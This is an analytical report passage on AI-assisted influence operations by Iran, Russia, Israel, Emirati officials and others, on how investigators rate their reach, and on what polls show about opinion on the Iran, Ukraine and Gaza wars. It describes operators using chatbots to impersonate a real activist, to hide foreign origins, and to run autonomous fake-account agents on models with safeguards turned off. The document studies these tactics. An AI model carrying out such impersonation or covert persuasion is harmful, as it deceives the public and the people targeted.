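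*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how a column by Ervin B. Hoskins, a fictional freelance writer, reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The newspaper's publisher received it through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied him with articles for years, and thought it a thoughtful piece for his readers. He trusted the service and did not check the author. PeaceVoice had not known that Hoskins was fictional either, and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

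As Mina points out, the arguments in these columns were not necessarily false. An editor who checked every fact might still have published a column that criticized American policy fairly but hid who wrote it. The operation reached readers who would have discounted the same column under an Iranian official's name.

Other operators have misused the names of real institutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that during the war, an official at an Iranian state propaganda body attributed false claims to three American research organisations, CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, concerned the war in Sudan. Its operators copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses.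 Neither speech mentioned the Emirates, and Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered them.

How much such borrowed authority sways people depends on the subject. In Guisinger and Saunders' experiment, experts with no party label changed the minds of both Democrats and Republicans about tariffs, but had no clear effect on views about bombing Iran. An invented institute would probably have the most influence on opinion about a war that people do not yet see in party terms, such as the one in Sudan.

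### Stories that politicians repeated

At least two fabricated stories about Ukraine have reached the US Congress. In late 2023, DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site that Wack and colleagues studied, was one of the outlets behind a false report that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated. Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts* describes the reaction in Washington, where Congress was debating military aid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, wrote that a vote for aid would subsidise "the most corrupt foreign war scheme in our nation's history". JD Vance, then a senator, asked whether Americans should lose social benefits so that Zelensky's ministers could buy bigger yachts.

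The second story claimed that Zelensky's inner circle was moving $50 million of stolen aid to the United Arab Emirates every month. In *The Disinformation Laundry in Action*, Maitland and Sadeghi traced it from a fringe Turkish website to Russian sites, then to Microsoft's news service MSN, then to a member of Congress, and finally back to Russian media, which could now cite an American politician.

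Greene and Vance already opposed the aid, so the yacht story did not change their positions. Congress approved a large aid package the following April. The delay before that vote had several causes, and nobody has shown that the yacht story was one of them.

AI played an indirect part in the yacht story. Wack and colleagues describe the false stories about Ukrainian corruption as carefully crafted. The AI-written articles around them probably served to make DC Weekly look like a working news site to readers who followed a link to the yacht story.

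### Operations aimed at Iranians

In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that encouraged Iranians to rise up against their government. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, the network posted an apparently AI-generated video of the explosion. Citizen Lab thought an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, but it had no conclusive proof.

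A second case is weaker evidence against Israel's government. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Its operators had built a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, along with more than 255 invented personas, some supporting the Iranian government and others opposing it. The intended customers were probably Arabic speakers in the Gulf. Anthropic caught the project at its pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used the personas.

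Iranian exiles ran the operation that most resembled the chatbot experiments. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an opposition group abroad. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts so it could imitate him, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was writing. At one point the impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people simultaneously.

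This operation took over an existing relationship, so unlike ordinary fake accounts, it did not have to persuade strangers to talk to it. This method reached very few people, and Anthropic did not report what the contacts came to believe.

Meanwhile, the Iranian government used AI to influence its own citizens. A "content factory" in the city of Mashhad repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to the services, and paid to spread them through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The aim was to sustain support at home, where the state can also block rival sources.

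### What AI changed in the work

The best evidence on productivity comes from DC Weekly, because the site's operators adopted AI on an identifiable date, 20 September 2023. Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. They excluded the two months before the switch from the comparison because output had fallen then, which would have exaggerated the gain.

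The site also seems to have widened its range of sources. It had been copying a few highly partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. With AI, it could rewrite stories from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and give them the desired slant. Some articles included stray notes from the model that revealed its instructions, including one to take a cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

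The researchers measured range by the entropy of each article's topics, which is zero when an article covers one topic and rises as it spreads over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures range only indirectly, because it describes the mix of topics within each article, not the variety across the whole site. Mentions of guns and crime also rose, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

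Operators also use AI to hide their foreign origins. The Russian operators behind the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. One such sign appears in text on the institute's website that OpenAI says did not come from its models. An article on Germany mentions "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, and a German or English writer would be unlikely to use "svetofor", the Russian word for a traffic light.

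AI influence operations now need less human work than when companies first reported on them. In 2024, operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel were using OpenAI's tools to write comments, fix code, and invent names and biographies for accounts (Michigan Public, 2024). Two years later, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had set up hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts, posted on current events and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. American officials and researchers described the campaigns as crude.

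These agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, often with the safeguards switched off. This affects detection as well as cost. A company cannot read the instructions that someone gives to a model on a private computer, whereas OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute's wider operation because its operators used ChatGPT for a few promotional posts. The documented cases therefore over-represent operations that relied on American chatbots, and may leave out competent operators.

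### How investigators measure reach

The AI companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which was devised at the Brookings Institution and runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 operations are active on one platform and get little pick-up from real people. Category 2 operations are active on several platforms but don't break out into genuine communities, while Category 3 operations show some signs of doing so. Higher categories require evidence such as wide public attention or an effect on policy.

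| Operation | Linked to | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X about Iran's strength, 2025 | Iran | 1 |
| Impersonated activist and allied media | Exiled Iranian opposition | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Low end of 3 |
| Three state propaganda bodies | Iran | 3 |
| Campaign on Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood | Emirati officials | 3 |

The ratings are rough. Anthropic gave the Iranian state bodies a 3 because channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, hardly an independent audience, passed on their content. It gave the exiles a 2, although their own media outlets did much the same. The scale also measures how far material spread, not whether it persuaded anyone.

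Some operations use outlets or channels that already have an audience. Anthropic found Russian state-media staff using Claude to write articles and on-screen text for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One post matching this material had about 2,000 views on Telegram, but other material was broadcast. The Burke Institute's operators had Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, a larger audience than their posts reached elsewhere.

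View counts can overstate how many people watched, because a person who watches four funeral videos adds four views and someone who scrolls past after a second may add one. The platforms do not report how many viewers were American adults. Accounts in Tuquero's sample averaged from 628 to 466,192 views, so the total depends heavily on a few successes, which an operator cannot count on repeating.

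### Reach, effect and what lasts

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but holds that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. The operations above bear this out. Investigators have counted articles, accounts and views, and have not surveyed the people who saw them. Until someone does, arithmetic can give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The change in national support is:

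change = share of adults reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

The fabricated funerals are a good test because they had the largest reported audience, with 40 million views by Cyabra's unconfirmed figure. If each viewer saw four videos and half the viewers were American adults, the videos would have reached 5 million American adults, or 1.9 per cent of about 260 million.

Next, suppose the videos made viewers two percentage points less likely to support the war. This is slightly more than the 1.6 points by which a real combat death in Afghanistan would have moved people who heard of it, if half the public had heard. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, as in the British chatbot experiment. The second column replaces the first two assumptions with deliberately extreme ones, that every view belongs to a different American adult and that the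 effect is ten points. Ten points is about half the effect of an open conversation with a chatbot in a hypothetical vote on basic income.

| | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| American adults reached | 5 million (1.9%) | 40 million (15.4%) |
| Fall in support among them | 2 points | 10 points |
| Immediate fall in national support | 0.04 points | 1.5 points |
| Fall after a month | 0.015 points | 0.6 points |

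Under the moderate assumptions, the videos turned 100,000 people against the war, and 40,000 of them still held that view a month later. No poll could detect either number, since even the extreme case is smaller than the usual margin of error of about three points. The result is proportional to each assumption, so doubling the audience doubles the result.

Repeating a campaign would increase its effect only modestly. If a campaign with an effect of 0.04 points ran every month, and each month 40 per cent of the previous month's effect remained, the total would level off at 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.07 points. The total would be higher if effects fade more slowly after the first month, as they may, but people may also react less strongly to weeping soldiers after seeing several of them.

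The effect on each viewer is the weakest number in the calculation, because no experiment has tested how a fabricated funeral video affects support for a war. The effect could be zero, since many viewers already opposed the war and others reacted with sympathy for the troops. It could also be negative if grief made some people want to finish the mission.

The formula also averages the effect over the whole country. An operation that reached 5 million people in a few closely contested states, or that supplied a senator with a story before a vote, could matter more than its effect on the national average implies.

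## Polls during the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Pollsters questioned Americans about Iran before the first strike, nearly every week during the early fighting, and again after the midterm elections in November 2026. AI-made videos of the war drew tens of millions of views during part of that period. The polls show when opinion moved and what else was happening at the time, but they do not separate people who had seen the videos from those who had not.

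### A small rally over Iran

Few Americans wanted a war with Iran before it began. In early February 2026, a University of Maryland poll found that 21 per cent of Americans, and 40 per cent of Republicans, favoured starting one. According to a Brookings article (2026) on the university's polling, opinion looked malleable at the time because Trump had not yet made his case and nearly a third of respondents had no view. In the week before the war, YouGov (2026) found 27 per cent in favour of attacking Iran and 49 per cent against.

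Approval of Trump's handling of Iran rose from 31 per cent in February to 39 per cent in the second week of the war, according to YouGov. Disapproval also rose, from 48 to 52 per cent, because fewer people were undecided. Among those with an opinion, approval rose from 39 to 43 per cent. By the end of March, YouGov found only 30 per cent approving and 60 per cent disapproving.

Ramsay and Gallagher found no rally that produced majority support. Trump's overall approval slipped from 41 per cent just before the war to 39 per cent on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. Their review of questions about the war begins on 28 February, so it would miss a rise between mid-February and the war's first days. But the rise in YouGov's polls was too small and brief to affect their main finding.

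Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. YouGov asked about overthrowing Iran's government by force in the week before the attacks and again as they began, with slightly different wording. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans. It fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats and from −17 to −27 among independents. It fell less nationally, from −9 to −14. Berinsky's account of party leadership predicts this kind of split when politicians disagree.

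### How far support fell

Support seems to have dropped from 50 per cent in Fox News's first poll to the thirties within weeks, but much of that drop comes from comparing different pollsters, with different wording and samples. The falls are smaller when the same pollster asks a similar question twice.

| Pollster and measure | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, support among registered voters | 40% (early March) | 34% (late July) |
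| Reuters/Ipsos, support | 38% (mid-March) | about 33% (late July) |
| Pew, "right decision" | 38% (March) | 38% (late April) |
| YouGov, "right decision" | 30% (April) | 25% (November) |
| Reagan Institute, approval of "military actions" | 54% (June) | 45% (November) |

Ramsay and Gallagher put support in Quinnipiac's July poll at 30 per cent, but Quinnipiac University's *6 in 10 Voters Oppose U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) gives 34 per cent in favour and 60 per cent against. *Fox News Poll* (Blanton, 2026) also recorded a modest change, with opposition rising from 50 per cent in the opening days to 56 per cent in July.

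Opinion varies far more by party than over time. In March, 71 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican told Pew that using force was the right decision, while 88 per cent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic called it wrong. Republicans were less united, as Daniller shows. Among people who called themselves Republicans, 79 per cent approved of Trump's handling of the conflict, compared with only 52 per cent of independents who leaned Republican. Among Republicans and leaners together, 49 per cent of those under 30 approved, compared with 84 per cent of those 65 and older.

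The largest change came among Republicans who do not identify with Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. In April, those who called the war the right decision outnumbered those who called it wrong by 18 points, but by July they trailed by 20, according to YouGov. Over the same months, the margin among MAGA Republicans fell only from +75 to +72. Some of this difference may come from relabelling, since Republicans who turn against the war may also stop calling themselves MAGA. But relabelling within the party cannot explain the ten-point fall in net support among Republicans as a whole.

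### Judgments that formed early

Most Americans doubted from the start that the Iran war would be short. In its first two days 56 per cent told CNN that a long-term conflict was likely, and within ten days 71 per cent told Quinnipiac that it would last months or longer. The war did last months, and people came to expect an even longer one. The share of voters who expected at least another year of fighting rose from 32 per cent in April to 55 per cent in late July, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. YouGov's *Half of Americans expect the Iran war to continue* (2026) reports that by September half of all adults expected at least another year.

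Opinions on planning changed less. In the opening days, 60 per cent told CNN that Trump had no clear plan, and in April 57 per cent told CBS he had no clear timeline and goals. A week into the war, 62 per cent of voters in a Quinnipiac poll thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. *Just one in three Americans back Iran war* (Erickson and Lange, 2026) reports that in July 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that Trump had not clearly explained the goals. Fox 29's *1 in 3 Americans support Iran war, new poll shows* (2026) adds that four in ten Republicans agreed.

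Majorities also wanted Congress to have a say. CNN found that 62 per cent favoured requiring congressional approval for further action, and 59 per cent of voters polled by Quinnipiac thought Trump should have obtained approval before attacking. When a longer question mentioned that a war powers resolution would require the removal of troops, 51 per cent were in favour and 44 per cent against. People may support congressional approval in principle more than they support its practical consequences.

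Most Americans already agreed with foreign operators who called the war endless or badly planned. Opinion was less settled on how the United States was fighting. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (2026) found Americans split in late March, a month after the strike on the school in Minab, on whether US forces were doing enough to avoid civilian casualties.

In late July, 35 per cent of Republicans thought the United States had won or was winning, but 59 per cent wanted it to take military action until it met its objectives, according to *Tracking Opinion on Iran War* (Telhami, 2026). At least 24 per cent of Republicans therefore wanted to continue the war without believing that the United States had won or was winning. This is some evidence against the theory that hope of victory sustains support, though a person can expect to win a war that is not yet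 going well.

### Fuel prices

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz early in the war, and by late March YouGov found that nearly all Americans thought the conflict was raising petrol prices. The share who called the cost of petrol a major source of stress rose from 27 per cent in February to 40 per cent in July, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave about equal priority to holding prices down, a level of agreement that few other questions about the war produced.

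People who noticed large price rises were much more likely to oppose the war. In early April, YouGov found that 65 per cent of those who thought local prices were going up a lot opposed it, compared with 38 per cent of those who saw small rises and 30 per cent of those who saw none. The gap probably overstates the effect of prices. The rise was national, so people's answers may reflect their politics as well as what they paid. A better test would compare places where prices rose by different amounts, as Karol and Miguel compared states with different numbers of casualties.

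The share of the public for whom petrol was a major worry rose by about 13 percentage points. If a third of those newly worried people had backed the war, and all of those backers turned against it, national support would have fallen by about four points, which is close to several of the falls in the table above. This rough calculation only indicates scale, because many of these people probably kept their views, and people with milder worries may have changed theirs.

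Rising gas prices cannot explain why the war was so unpopular from the start. CNN found that about six in ten respondents disapproved within two days, before drivers had felt much of the increase. Ramsay and Gallagher argue that the public's rejection of the war "went well beyond a reaction to rising gas prices", and early poll answers on diplomacy, planning and Congress support their argument. Higher prices more plausibly helped reduce support later, or kept it from recovering during the ceasefire.

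High prices do not always push people towards withdrawal, either. In the Reagan Institute's November survey, 65 per cent of respondents thought keeping oil flowing through the strait should be a very or extremely important aim of American policy. Someone who blames Iran for the price of petrol may want the navy to force the strait open, while someone who blames Trump may want him to make a deal.

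### American deaths in late July

The ceasefire collapsed in July, and heavier strikes by both sides killed several Americans. A photograph in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) shows Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saluting at Dover Air Force Base on 22 July as soldiers carry the remains of Private Isabella Gonzales. Trump's approval rating, flat for months, began to fall again, and by mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

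Telhami's team polled just before and just after that week began, on 17–19 July and 20–26 July. Between the two polls, the share who wanted the war to end "now" rose from 52 to 57 per cent, which Telhami attributes to talk of escalation. But the share who wanted military action to continue also rose, from 24 to 27 per cent, while "I don't know" answers fell from 22 to 16 per cent. More people had formed an opinion, or were willing to give one, but among those who took a side, 68 per cent wanted the war to end in both polls.

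The deaths may still have affected opinion. At the rate that Fetzer and colleagues estimated for Afghanistan, a few deaths would raise support for withdrawal too little for two ordinary polls to detect. The polls also cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effects of other events in the same days. Trump threatened massive new bombing, and the House of Representatives voted 214 to 208 to halt military action. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Majority of Americans want Iran war to end now, poll finds* (2026) describes the vote as a signal to Trump that his support in Congress was weakening.

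An AP-NORC poll from that week gave a very different result. When offered a choice between continuing the attacks, stopping them, and pausing them to seek a new ceasefire, only 23 per cent chose to stop, while 30 per cent chose a pause and 23 per cent chose to continue. Telhami's option to end the war "now" included pursuing any remaining aims through diplomacy, so it probably attracted both people who wanted to stop and people who preferred a pause.

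### The newest polls and two ways to read them

Americans still disagreed about the Iran war after the midterm elections. RealClearPolitics lists three November polls. The Reagan Institute found 45 per cent approving of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year" and 50 per cent disapproving. Reuters/Ipsos found 26 per cent approving of Trump's handling of Iran and 62 per cent disapproving. YouGov found 25 per cent calling the war the right decision and 57 per cent the wrong one. The "wrong" share was the same in July, before four more months of blockade and an election lost partly over the war.

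Opponents of the Iran war emphasise that it never had much public support. DeCamp's *Poll* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, highlights a Reuters/Ipsos finding that 71 per cent of Americans, including 51 per cent of Republicans, wanted the new Democratic Congress to pass legislation ending the war. Lange's *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (2026) reports the same 71 per cent. In the Chicago Council's survey (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026), 68 per cent thought the war's costs had outweighed its benefits. Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that asking the public for sacrifices would be increasingly dangerous.

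Supporters of the war can point out that people who dislike it do not necessarily want to give in to Iran. Early in the war most people saw Iran as a real threat, and slightly more people thought killing Iran's leaders was justified than unjustified. In November 55 per cent backed expanding air and naval operations without ground troops, including 34 per cent of those who disapproved of the action so far. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) describes a public divided over the war but in favour of limited operations. *Poll shows percentage of Americans who think Iran war is ‘worth fighting’* (Kresak, 2026) reports that the White House responded to the July polls by telling reporters that people care most about having a commander in chief who takes "bold action to keep them safe".

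Both readings are incomplete. In the Reagan survey, 58 per cent also thought it very or extremely important to end the conflict quickly, even without achieving all its goals, which is hard to reconcile with majority support for more bombing. In July, 65 per cent told YouGov that the United States should make a deal as soon as possible, but only 36 per cent still wanted one if Iran kept its enriched uranium. The Democrats were also slow to benefit from opposition to the war. In April, slightly more voters trusted Trump and the Republicans on Iran than trusted the Democrats. By late August the Democrats had a slight lead, according to Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026).

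### Ukraine

Since May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology has asked Ukrainians whether Ukraine should refuse to give up any territory, even if the war lasts longer, or could give some up to achieve peace and keep its independence. At first 82 per cent rejected any concession and 10 per cent would accept one. The share rejecting any concession stayed at 80 per cent or more until the autumn of 2023. It fell to 74 per cent that December, to 55 per cent in May 2024 and to 51 per cent in December 2024, when 38 per cent would accept giving up some territory.

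The decline followed bad news, as Ukraine's counteroffensive failed in the summer and autumn of 2023, American aid stalled in Congress that winter and the town of Avdiivka fell in February 2024. By contrast, the forged video of Zelensky surrendering, released in March 2022, had no visible effect, since four in five Ukrainians rejected any concession two months later. This is weak evidence, because no comparable poll exists from before the video. The institute also polls by telephone in areas under government control, so it misses occupied regions, and some people may hesitate to tell a stranger that they would give up land.

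Ukrainian support for negotiations grew faster than support for conceding territory. Gallup found that the share of Ukrainians in favour of fighting until victory fell from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in 2025, while about half still refused to give up territory. An operation that persuaded tired people to want talks would therefore not have persuaded them to accept Russia's terms.

In the United States, support for aid split along party lines. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought the country was giving Ukraine too much rose from 9 per cent in March 2022 to 40 per cent in January 2023 and 48 per cent in December 2023. Most of that rise came before the false story about Zelensky's yachts spread in late 2023, and while some prominent Republicans were attacking the aid. Support recovered or held in other measures. In April 2026 a majority wanted to maintain or increase military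 aid, according to YouGov's *Support for military aid to Ukraine is higher* (2026). By November support for sending weapons had fallen again in the Reagan Institute's survey, though a majority backed security guarantees for Ukraine as part of a peace agreement.

European opinion changed less than American opinion. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, support for paying for weapons for Ukraine fell from about two-thirds in 2022 to about six in ten by late 2023. During those years, Russian operators were imitating the websites of German and French newspapers. European governments mostly agreed about the aid while American politicians argued over it, which fits the theory that people follow their leaders. But costs, distance from Russia and the news also differed.

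### Gaza

American approval of Israel's military action in Gaza fell from 50 per cent in November 2023 to 36 per cent in March 2024 and 32 per cent in July 2025, according to Gallup. Over the same period, Democrats' approval fell from 36 per cent to 8, while Republicans' dipped from 71 per cent to 64 in March 2024 but was back at 71 in July 2025. The Palestinian death toll passed 30,000 in early 2024. Survey experiments suggest that civilian deaths lower support for a war, which may explain the dip among Republicans, but if the effect were general, it should have lasted as the toll kept rising. Party loyalty, different news sources or a belief that Hamas was to blame may have restored Republicans' support.

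Attitudes to Israel have continued to worsen since the war with Iran began. In the Reagan Institute's newest survey, opposition to sending Israel weapons exceeded support for the first time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*. The war may have contributed. In a poll from its first week, 56 per cent of respondents thought it benefited Israel more than the United States, but the poll's sponsor, the Institute for Middle East Understanding, is a pro-Palestinian group with an interest in the result.

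In the spring of 2024, Pew found that 39 per cent of Israelis were satisfied with the scale of the response in Gaza, 34 per cent thought it had not gone far enough and 19 per cent thought it had gone too far. By mid-2025, a large majority of Israelis wanted to end the war in exchange for the release of all the hostages. Pew Research Center's *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* (2026) reported that in April 2026, 75 per cent of Israelis thought the American attack on Iran was the right decision, compared with 38 per cent of Americans and 2 per cent of Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Opinion depended heavily on which country people thought the attack protected.

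### Why the polls cannot score a campaign

In both March and April 2026, Pew found that 59 per cent called the attack on Iran the wrong decision and 38 per cent the right one. Fake videos of funerals and weeping soldiers were circulating throughout, but the polls are not precise enough to show that they had no effect. Pew's March result has a margin of error of 1.8 points. With a similar sample in April, the margin on the change between the two would be about 2.5 points. The most extreme estimate of the funeral videos' effect, a fall of 1.5 points, is smaller than that margin.

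Steady polls can also hide influences that cancel out. If fabricated funerals lowered support by a point and the White House's videos of successful strikes raised it by a point, the polls would not move. Nobody knows what support would have been without either. It might have recovered during the April ceasefire, and a campaign that kept it low would then have succeeded. Polls that ask only about support also miss some effects, such as doubts about a genuine photograph of dead children or distrust of the armed forces' official accounts.

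Falling support for a war does not prove that an influence operation worked, either. In late March, YouGov found 28 per cent support for the Iran war and 59 per cent opposition, and someone could have attributed this to AI videos. A week later, support was 34 per cent and opposition 53, although the videos were still spreading. Weekly swings of that size may be sampling error or reactions to the news. Longer declines in support coincide with higher fuel prices, a broken ceasefire, American deaths and open disagreement among politicians, any of which could explain them.

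Polls can mislead people about whether an influence campaign worked. The Israeli campaign that imitated American voters used fake accounts to urge Democrats in Congress to keep funding Israel's operations, while approval of those operations among Democratic voters fell by 28 points. Few people would attribute that fall to a few hundred fake accounts, because the news from Gaza explains it much better. Over Iran, opinion moved in the direction the operators presumably wanted, so it is easier to credit them with a change that the war itself could have produced.
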